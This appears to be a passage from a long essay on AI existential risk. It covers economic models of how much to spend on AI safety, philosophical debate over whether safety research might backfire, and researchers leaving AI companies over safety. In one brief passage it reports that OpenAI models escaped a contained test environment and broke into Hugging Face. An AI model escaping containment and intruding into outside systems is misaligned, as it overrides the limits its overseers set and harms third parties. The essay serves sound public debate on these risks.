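| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other uncertain figures. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations where optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8%.

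The zeros come from cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate test for when the best spending is zero. The test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). If the product is below 1, the best spending is zero. The baseline gives 3. If safety spending were ten times less effective, the product would be 0.3, and the recommended spending would drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

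### Ten years of costs

The baseline result doesn't fit the simple calculation that Jones begins with, in which a life is worth $10 million and removing a 1% risk is therefore worth at most $100,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 by the same calculation.

The cause, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper, seems to be a mismatch of units. The 0.6 in the test is a benefit worth 60% of *one* year's GDP. The model compares it with a yearly share of GDP as though people paid that share once, but they pay it ten times. If we count all ten payments, the factor of 10 in the test cancels, leaving 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The best spending in the baseline is therefore zero, just as if safety work were ten times less effective. It would presumably also be zero in many more than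 a third of the simulations.

A large budget can still be justified, but only by a higher probability of catastrophe. With the other baseline figures unchanged and all ten payments counted, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At an initial risk of 10%, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP, which is the amount Jones gives for a 1% risk. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey also put the risk at 10%, but with no end date, while Jones considers the risk of a catastrophe within a decade or so.

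Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk. But that figure is the value of eliminating the risk completely, which no available policy would do.

### How much risk the money has to remove

Nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes, so it is more useful to ask how much it would have to remove to be worth spending. This is the precaution rule applied to money instead of lives. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. The table ignores discounting and the lives of everyone outside the United States.

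| US spending | Total over ten years | Cut in risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion a year | $10 billion | 0.0003 points (1 in 340,000) |
| 0.1% of GDP a year | $310 billion | 0.009 points (1 in 11,000) |
| 1% of GDP a year | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points (1 in 1,100) |
| 15.8% of GDP a year | $49 trillion | 1.4 points (1 in 70) |

The spending in the last row can't be worthwhile if the whole risk is only 1%. The spending in the third row could be, if it removed at least a tenth of that risk. If it removed a fifth, or 0.2 points, the benefit would be $6.8 trillion, about twice the cost. If the work turned out to be ten times less effective than that, the benefit would be $680 billion and the country would have wasted most of its money. The first row is much safer. If $10 billion cut the risk by 0.01 points, the benefit would be 34 times the cost, and still more than three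 times the cost if the work were ten times less effective.

A tenfold error is possible, because models of safety spending differ by more than that. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's output of the entire economy on safety removes a quarter of the risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Gan's figures describe an assumed scenario and aren't forecasts, but they show that safety could require a much smaller sacrifice if a small amount of well-timed research can make later systems less dangerous.

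The cost of reducing the risk is also hard to measure from a budget alone. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that we can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Months of compulsory testing, for example, may cost the government very little but delay useful systems.

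### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of reasoning to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They estimate that a package of precautions would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a steep 7% yearly discount, the benefit is $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

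If the package worked ten times less well, these ratios would fall to 0.16 and 2, so the cautious version of the argument would fail, but the version they believe would still hold. Their estimate of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement rather than a measurement. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which many readers will find modest.

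Most of the $400 billion would go on pandemics, partly because monitoring sewage for new diseases is expensive. Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance would cost no more than $10 billion over the decade. On their harshest assumptions, that spending would be worth its cost if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The case for spending that much is strong, even for someone who thinks most fears about AI are exaggerated.

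Shulman and Thornley offer the cost-benefit test partly as a limit on public spending. If a government treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral catastrophe, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think there are moral objections to imposing policies like that on them. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so the policies it supports rarely cost them much more than the benefits are worth to them. Longtermists may think this limit is too low, but it prevents a small reduction in risk from justifying unlimited sacrifice.

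### What anyone spends now

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending. Among leading companies, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, comes closest to giving a recent figure. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors doesn't disclose its spending on safety research and says the returns are currently unclear. But the company has said that 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

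Multiplying the two gives roughly $360 million for six months, or $700 million a year. This estimate covers computing but not salaries, and it extrapolates from one week to half a year. It also includes internal uses that may be unrelated to research.

Donors add less. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, and that in 2026 Macroscopic plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. Some of these sums may include money for other causes, and the bulletin gives no total for the unpublished AI safety grants of Coefficient Giving, another large funder.

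Even if five companies each spent as much on AI safety as Anthropic seems to, and donors and governments added $1 billion, the total would be under $5 billion a year, or about 0.015% of US GDP. One per cent of GDP would be more than 60 times as much, and slightly more than all private investment in AI in the United States in 2025, which was $285.9 billion according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A field this small seems very unlikely to be able to spend that much well next year.

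But spending has already grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The cheapest safety work may therefore be finished, and past results are a poor guide to what the next $10 billion would achieve. A government could raise its budget in stages, continuing only if outside reviewers found that the work was reducing risk.

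### Who has to pay

This duty falls on societies. It could require a country to spend a noticeable share of its income, but it ends when the next dollar would buy more safety elsewhere or citizens would rather keep it. Spending $10 billion a decade isn't radical. The required amount becomes radical only if the risk is well above 1% and spending is effective at reducing it, and even then the duty doesn't require radical methods. How much each citizen owes beyond their taxes is a separate question about fair shares.

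Governments have not met similar duties very well. Chevalier calculates that American spending on deflecting asteroids implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. It seems more likely that this is because voters can't judge whether the budget is big enough, and each country hopes others will pay, than because the public minds extinction less than the same number of separate deaths. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. If the public does mind extinction less, every threshold in the break-even table should be more than ten times higher.

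AI gives countries and companies an even stronger reason to leave the cost to others, because those that don't pay can also profit by moving faster. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones calls the companies' race a prisoner's dilemma and suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. A tax in one country might move the work abroad. Sharing the cost can also make larger programmes worthwhile. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but if a group of countries split the bill, each would get the whole reduction in risk for part of the price.

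## A grant that might help or harm: acting without knowing the direction of the effect

Jones, Shulman and Thornley all assume that spending money on AI safety lowers the risk, and ask only by how much. A donor may doubt that it lowers the risk at all. Suppose she has a few thousand dollars to give away. A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria could use the money to save about one child. Or she could make one of the 10,000 equal contributions to the safety programme in the earlier example. In expectation, her contribution would save 800 lives if the research works as intended and, we can suppose, cause 800 deaths if it backfires.

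### How safety research might backfire

The physicist Michael Nielsen has argued that research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, also speeds up the development of dangerous ones. A system that follows instructions is easier to sell and worries governments less, so it attracts more investment. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Safety researchers helped develop this technique, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Nielsen also thinks even obedient systems could be catastrophic, because some of their users will want to do harm.

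A small acceleration can cancel a project's benefit. Suppose a project removes 2% of the risk but also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, which leaves less time for other safety research. If that other research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the project does net harm if the systems arrive more than about ten weeks sooner. Nobody can estimate a research project's effect on the pace of a whole industry that precisely.

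One reply is that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and would probably have found a similar technique soon anyway. In that case, safety researchers brought it forward by a short time at most. The risk of harm also varies between projects. Work on detecting whether a model is deceiving its operators has less obvious commercial value than work on making it helpful, although a reassuring test result might persuade a company to release a model sooner. So a donor can reduce the risk by choosing her project carefully, but probably can't eliminate it.

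The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne worry instead that safety work may make later failures worse. They assume that AI systems will fail sooner or later, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing. Similarly, good equipment lets a climber who is bound to fall get higher first, and a fall from thirty metres is worse than a fall from three. We might avoid failure altogether or limit the damage, but they doubt that fallible people can do either reliably enough.

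The argument holds even if failure isn't certain. Suppose an early accident would kill 10,000 people and end AI development for good. Safety work would prevent the accident, but development would then continue, with a 1% chance of human extinction later. In expectation, the safety work would lead to about 80 million more deaths.

I think the weaker assumption is that an early accident would stop AI development. After most industrial accidents, companies fix the fault and carry on. If AI companies did the same, they would build the more powerful systems anyway, and neglecting safety would add an early accident to the later danger. The argument is strongest for safety measures whose absence would lead governments to halt development.

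### Simple and complex cluelessness

Buying nets could backfire too, since nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences. In an example from the philosopher James Lenman, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and about two thousand years later one of her descendants is Hitler. Lenman concluded that if an act's total consequences determine whether it is right, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

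Hilary Greaves calls cases like this "simple cluelessness" and thinks they are less troubling than they look. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than to expect that killing her would lead to one in some other way. The two possibilities cancel out in his expected value calculation, so he can decide based on the effects he can foresee.

An act's unforeseen effects can have an expected value of zero even if they don't actually cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 such effects, each equally likely to save a life or cost one. The net total will typically be around 100 lives saved or lost, but its expected value is zero. If each effect instead has a 51% chance of saving a life, the expected total is 200 lives saved. If we know only that the chance is between 49% and 51%, the expected total could be anywhere from 200 lives lost to 200 saved. So a slight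 systematic tendency is enough to stop the unknown effects from cancelling in expectation, even if nobody knows its direction.

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to expect one option to turn out systematically better, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Research that reduces the chance of disaster but speeds up AI is a good example. Giving out malaria nets may be another, because children who survive malaria may add to population growth, which could speed up economic development or use up scarce resources.

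### When the probability is a range

Let *p* be the probability that the safety grant helps. Its expected value in lives is

800*p* − 800(1 − *p*) = 800(2*p* − 1).

The grant's expected value is 160 lives if *p* is 0.6 and −160 if *p* is 0.4. If the donor has an imprecise credence running from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value therefore ranges from −160 to 160 lives. For simplicity, suppose the nets save one life for certain and have no other effects.

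Maximality tells her to reject an option only if some other option is better at *every* probability in the range. The nets are better when *p* is 0.4 and the grant is better when *p* is 0.6, so she may choose either. Maximin, which ranks options by their worst case, would choose the nets. The two options are equally good when *p* is just over 0.5006, so if she could raise the bottom of her range from 0.4 to 0.51, the grant would be better throughout the range. It would be worth at least 16 lives, and maximality would require it.

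Even if the nets saved two children instead of one, which is clearly better, maximality would still permit the grant. It would rule out the grant only if the nets saved more than 160 lives. This can cause trouble in a series of choices. Suppose the donor switches from nets that would save two children to the grant, and then from the grant to nets that would save one. Maximality permits each switch, but she ends up saving one child instead of two. The usual remedy is to compare whole plans in advance and reject any whose outcome is clearly worse than another's.

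### The argument from unawareness

She might hope to narrow her range by thinking harder. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this won't help an impartial altruist, meaning someone who wants to do the most good for everyone affected, however distant. The argument has three premises:

1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
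2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect the total for one act to be higher than, lower than or equal to the total for the other.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts *is* that coarse, because we can describe many outcomes only vaguely and have never thought of others.

DiGiovanni therefore concludes that we have no impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. This applies to buying nets as well as to AI safety, but it doesn't imply that nothing we do matters. Someone who accepts it can still be honest, keep promises and act out of compassion. The donor might therefore buy nets out of compassion for the child, without claiming that the nets make the world better overall.

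Some people reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so we can treat them as cancelling out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the effects doesn't show that they exactly balance. Discovering a new possible consequence would change what we expect from those we still haven't discovered, and so upset the balance. One reader, commenting on *Cluelessness*, thought this was good news, because if new information tells us the direction of our errors, we should correct the estimate and act on it. That is sensible once we have the information, but it doesn't tell us what the estimate should be beforehand.

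A more promising reply is that our judgements only have to be slightly better than chance. If the donor thinks the grant will help, and people who make such judgements are right 51% of the time, the grant saves 16 lives in expectation, while the nets save one. DiGiovanni responds that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are even that reliable. Forecasters have done well on near-term questions, but we may be more likely to think of hypotheses that interest us, which could bias our judgement about the far future in either direction. DiGiovanni thinks there is no clear way to weigh these considerations. I find this hard to dismiss, because such a small difference in reliability changes the grant's expected value so much.

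Another worry is that the argument proves too much. We can't list all the consequences of taking a job or passing a law, yet nobody thinks this makes us clueless about every ordinary decision. DiGiovanni answers that we would usually make the same ordinary decision however we filled in the missing details, and that we have a long record of success in similar situations. Impartial altruists have no such record, and have repeatedly discovered considerations that made ideas that had seemed good look bad.

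The evidence for those reversals is thinner than one might expect. In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, a reader asks for a case in which people were confident that something did good and later became just as confident that it did harm. DiGiovanni had suggested early efforts to warn people about advanced AI, which may have inspired some of those warned to build it. The reader guesses that most of those involved were never that confident. If so, the example doesn't show a reversal, but it suggests that people went ahead when, like our donor, they couldn't rule out doing harm.

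According to DiGiovanni, Chappell rejects the conclusion because some acts are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. This is convincing if we consider only the child in front of us, but less so if we consider the total effect of saving that child on everyone who will ever live, because we have to work out that effect and can't perceive it.

### Deciding by the effects we can judge

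Even if we can't work out the total, the child seems to give the donor a reason to buy nets. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to turn this thought into a theory. They propose that we set aside, or bracket, the beneficiaries whose interests we can't assess, and decide based on the rest.

Their main example, adapted from Mogensen, compares buying nets with granting a wish to a critically ill child. Suppose the nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to the other child. Future people gain 50 if the world's resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance that they run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anywhere from 20% to 80% if she buys nets. The wish is then worth 6 overall, while the nets are worth between −60 and 30, so maximality permits either. For future people alone, the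 wish is worth 5 and the nets are worth between −70 and 20. We can't tell which donation is better for them, so under bracketing we leave them out. That leaves 10 against 1, and the donor should buy nets. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30% instead of 20%, but the nets would then never be better than the wish for future people, and there would be no reason to leave them out.)

She should also prefer nets to the safety grant. The grant might raise or lower everyone's chance of surviving advanced AI, so we set those effects aside, and the child is clearly better off with a net.

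There are two ways to do the bracketing. The bottom-up version considers one person at a time, leaves out everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, and adds up the rest. The top-down version looks for the largest groups whose combined interests we *can* assess and follows their verdict if they agree. The difference matters in the next example, where we have no idea how likely X is:

| Option | If X is true | If X is false |
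| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cat 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cat 10 |
| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cat 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cat 0 |

We can't say whether A or B is better for Ben, or which is better for Cat. Bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out and recommends A because it is better for Ann. But B produces a total of 20 whatever happens, and A produces only 11. Top-down bracketing recommends B, because we can assess all three people together even though we can't assess Ben and Cat separately. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

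*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a 2026 essay competition entry, defends the other version. If our reasons to help come from individual people, Ann has a complaint against B, and nobody else has a clear complaint against A. I think this gives too little weight to Ben and Cat, since one of them is certain to lose 10 or more if we choose A. It seems a poor way to respect individuals to ignore that loss because we can't tell which of them will suffer it.

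Either version can rank options in a circle:

| Option | If X is true | If X is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 10 |
| B | Ann 1, Ben 20 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |
| C | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 20 |

We can't tell whether A or B is better for Ben, so we choose A because it is better for Ann. We choose B over C for the same reason. But C is better than A for Ben whatever happens, and he gains more than Ann loses, so we choose C over A. Someone who starts with A and foresees that a series of trades will leave them with B may then accept a slightly worse version of A to avoid those trades, even though they could have kept A.

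Kollin and colleagues reply that any of the three options is permissible when someone faces them all at once. For a series of choices, they first discard every plan that involves a step clearly worse in total value, then use bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. This prevents the pointless loss. They admit that people who follow this method may not always gather information when they should, which is a serious gap for a donor who could pay for a study of whether safety research backfires.

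It is also unclear who the beneficiaries are. Our choices affect who will be born, so we often can't compare how the same future person would fare under each option. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time might work better, but a region has no interests of its own. DiGiovanni, who helped write the paper, has since come to doubt that the best-motivated versions of the approach can guide action at all, because nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

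If bracketing does work, Kollin and colleagues think it favours near-term causes, because we are usually more clueless about the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think we are less clueless than that, and doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as little as one life per $100,000. Others point out that some events, such as extinction, would fix the course of history, which makes their long-run effects easy to judge. Kollin and colleagues answer that we may still not know whether a particular act makes such an event more or less likely. They cite Simon Friederich's examples of precautions that could backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for instance, might weaken deterrence, and studying new pathogens might help someone make a weapon.

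But for AI, knowing the direction of the effect matters more than whether it is near or far. If the donor could narrow her range to between 0.51 and 0.6, the grant would be good for nearly everyone now alive. Their combined gain would be at least 16 expected lives, more than the nets could save, so bracketing would favour the AI safety grant without any appeal to future generations.

### The case for a best guess

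Many people would tell the donor to settle on one probability and act on it. In an exchange below *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), one reader argued that making a best guess at the number works well for short-term decisions and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. DiGiovanni replied that there is no good reason to pick one number from the range over another. Picking one anyway does no harm in most short-term decisions, because any number in the range leads to the same choice. But this donor would buy nets if she picked 0.49 and fund research if she picked 0.51.

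Gregory Lewis thinks a person in this position does have a best guess, but a fragile one that new evidence could easily change. Suppose the donor's best guess is 50%, so she plans to buy nets and save one life. A study would move her guess to 40% or 60%, with equal probability. She would buy nets in the first case and fund the research in the second, for an average of (1 + 160) / 2, or 80.5 lives. The study is therefore worth almost 80 additional lives. That is a good reason to investigate before giving, if a study could shift her guess that much. If no affordable study would change her mind, she should act on the guess she has.

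*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* warns donors against trying to escape cluelessness too easily. Suppose someone decides that bed nets are good for the long run because healthier children make the economy grow. If growth is what matters most, they should look for whatever increases it most before donating, and it would be a strange coincidence if that turned out to be the charity they had already chosen for other reasons.

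Tarsney examines another difficulty, which he calls the epistemic challenge to longtermism. Even if we change the future for the better, later events may wipe out the difference. If the chance of this is 1% each year, the difference lasts 100 years on average, and if it is 0.01%, 10,000 years. Tarsney finds that, on plausible assumptions, working for the far future can still have higher expected value than near-term work, but that this result may depend on a small chance that the future is vast, for instance because people settle other star systems.

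His model addresses the objection that our influence fades, but it helps less when a donor doesn't know whether her influence is good or bad. If later events cancel nine tenths of the grant's effect, its value ranges from −16 to +16 instead of from −160 to +160, and she still can't say whether the grant is better than saving one life.

### The 2026 competition

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument. It received 76 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but not the prize of up to $50,000 for an essay that transformed the debate, and said they had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni; Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper;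 and Mogensen, whose work defends cluelessness. Aldred said he had tried to recruit other experts.

Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose two research grants rest on opposite assumptions about how companies will build advanced AI, exactly one of which is right. The grant that relies on the right assumption will save 800 lives, and the other grant will save nobody. The probability that the first assumption is right lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so each grant would save between 80 and 720 lives in expectation. A third option would certainly save 100.

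Neither grant beats the sure 100 on every probability. But tossing a coin to choose between the grants is worth 400 lives on every probability, so we can reject the sure 100. Thornley shows that, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't the best on any probability in the range, some random mixture of other options is better than it on all of them. He concludes that we should choose an option that is uniquely best on at least one probability, which we can do by settling on a best guess at the probability and maximising expected value.

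The argument shows that even a clueless person can rule some options out, but it doesn't help our donor much, because the nets are best when *p* is below 0.5006 and the grant is best when *p* is above it. Clifton adds that being best on one probability is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one probability but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. He is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views, and doubts that we can always identify the options that Thornley's rule excludes.

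Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects that maximality is too abrupt, because a single probability can make an option permissible even when that option is worse on all the others. Suppose the donor's range runs from 0.4995 to 0.99. The grant is much better than nets at nearly every probability in that range, but at the bottom it is worth −0.8 lives, so maximality still allows her to buy nets. If the range started at 0.501, maximality would require her to fund the research.

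He proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, subtracts one from the other, and divides the difference by half the combined width of the ranges. With *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, the grant's midpoint is 0 and half its width is 160. The nets have a midpoint of 1 and no width. The result is −1/160, a barely detectable preference for nets. With *p* between 0.45 and 0.65, the grant's midpoint rises to 80 and the result is 79/160, or about 0.49, a substantial preference for the grant.

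I think a graded verdict is closer to how a sensible person would describe the evidence. But moving the range by only 0.05 changes the answer completely, and nobody can set its edges that precisely. Clifton raises the same problem and suspects the edges are too vague for us to state even a degree of preference.

### Splitting the grant

Many donors would give half the money to each cause. If the benefits are proportional to the money, the expected benefit is half a life from the nets plus between −80 and +80 lives from the research. The split halves the possible harm from the research, but the nets offset very little of what remains. If *p* is 0.4, she would have to give less than 1/160 of her money to the research for the donation as a whole to do no expected harm.

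Splitting the money between the two grants in Thornley's example is a much better hedge. Exactly one of them is right, so giving half to each saves 400 lives for certain, assuming again that half the money does half the good. A loss on one grant comes with a gain on the other, whereas malaria nets don't become more effective when AI safety research goes wrong.

Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Teruji Thomas have argued that donors who dislike risk may be confusing the desire that the world goes well with the desire to make a difference themselves. Suppose ten people will be rescued if a coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. You can change the arrangement so that one person is rescued if it lands heads and eleven if it lands tails. This plainly makes the world's prospects better, because even chances of ten and zero rescues become even chances of eleven and one. But the difference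 you make is nine fewer people rescued if the coin lands heads and eleven more if it lands tails, so someone sufficiently anxious about doing harm would refuse.

When many people share this anxiety, it can lead them to save fewer lives overall. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take a separate gamble with a 10% chance of saving 20. If they all play safe because each gamble has a 90% chance of saving nobody, they save 1,000 people. If they all gamble, they save 2,000 on average, and the chance that they save fewer than 1,000 is less than one in a million.

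That example relies on the gambles being independent, but contributions to AI safety mostly aren't. If alignment research speeds up dangerous systems, thousands of donors will have made the same mistake. A community that cares about how the world goes therefore has a reason to spread its money across approaches that wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

But this doesn't require any single donor to split a few thousand dollars. If 1,000 people each give half to nets and half to research, they pay for the same work as 500 who give everything to nets and 500 who give everything to research. A donor who wants the right mixture should look at what the others are funding and give to whatever is short of money. She might understandably split her money anyway, out of some loyalty to both causes or only to spare herself the distress of having saved nobody.

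She could also keep the money until she knows more, which DiGiovanni mentions as a possible response to cluelessness. One objection, in the discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, is that whoever decides later may choose badly with a larger sum, and that a growing fund may become a target for groups with military and political power. As with a pause in AI development, waiting is useful only if she expects to learn something, and in the meantime a child who could have had a net this year may die of malaria.

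## Researchers who resign and researchers who stay: how much one person owes

A donor who is unsure about AI safety research risks a few thousand dollars. Some people who build AI have a harder decision, because they think their own employers may be helping to cause a catastrophe. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic said he was largely right.

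### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes much of his statement. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were racing to build superintelligence first because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly.

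His claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but that he fears later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected the race to push companies into cutting corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he considers the companies' safety work real but inadequate. In October he told the New York City Council that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that he called for "some kind of slowdown on the frontier".

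Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, though he still has shares in OpenAI. He had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety job, but Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quotes him as saying that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied, "Jacob is correct here — we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He had already said in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he was very worried about future models, though he called most current ones "pretty well aligned". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*,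 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that he found the replies from people who still worked at Anthropic more shocking than the resignation.

Hubinger's position is consistent, however, because someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that their own job makes this less likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, gives the fullest defence of this position in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in this. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He took the job because he thought it might be where he could help most, and said he would leave if he concluded this was a mistake.

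Employees can object at much less personal risk than by resigning. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a contained test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. An employee risks little by signing a letter that senior colleagues have also signed. Signing also commits an employee to little, since someone can want the means to slow AI down without wanting to use them yet.

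### Complicity and replaceability

Coxon said that at first he only wanted to leave, because "I can't be part of this anymore". This is an argument from complicity, the idea that we shouldn't take part in a serious wrong even if it would happen without us. The usual reply is that someone else will do the job. An opinion piece carried by NDTV sympathizes with those who leave but says that staff who quit over safety "will simply be replaced".

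Being replaceable makes less difference than people tend to assume. Suppose a year of one researcher's work on pretraining raises the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, which amounts to 800 expected deaths. If she quits, the company takes a month to find a replacement who is 95% as productive. Her departure then removes about 13% of the year's effect and saves about 100 lives in expectation. But if the replacement is more productive, or less careful, her departure could make things worse. To estimate the effect of a real resignation, we would need to know how long such jobs stay empty, whether projects slow down in the meantime and who takes the jobs.

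The same reasoning applies to people who stay to work on safety. If Anthropic could quickly hire someone almost as good as Hubinger, he contributes much less by staying than the importance of his work suggests. It is unfair to excuse people who make models more capable because they are replaceable, but ignore replaceability when crediting people who make models safer.

Companies also argue that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't. Carlsmith thinks this is the only viable justification for building it, because he doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. One could answer that every company is in the same position and that each should do what it wants all of them to do. Carlsmith replies that some competitors would carry on even if Anthropic held back. That may be true, but each company would say the same even if all of them were wrong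 about the others.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will do the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice overlooks how much it matters that George himself would be doing work that violates his deepest commitments.

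Williams's example explains why someone might refuse the job, but it doesn't show that everyone should. Carlsmith accepts that an employee usually strengthens whatever the company is doing, for good or ill, but he thinks a particular job can do good even in a company that does harm overall. By that standard, testing models for deception is easier to defend than pretraining them, which directly makes them more capable. Coxon's worry about safety jobs would be stronger with evidence that those jobs help a company race, for instance by attracting recruits who would otherwise stay away or reassuring regulators without reducing the danger.

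### Influence from within and the value of a public signal

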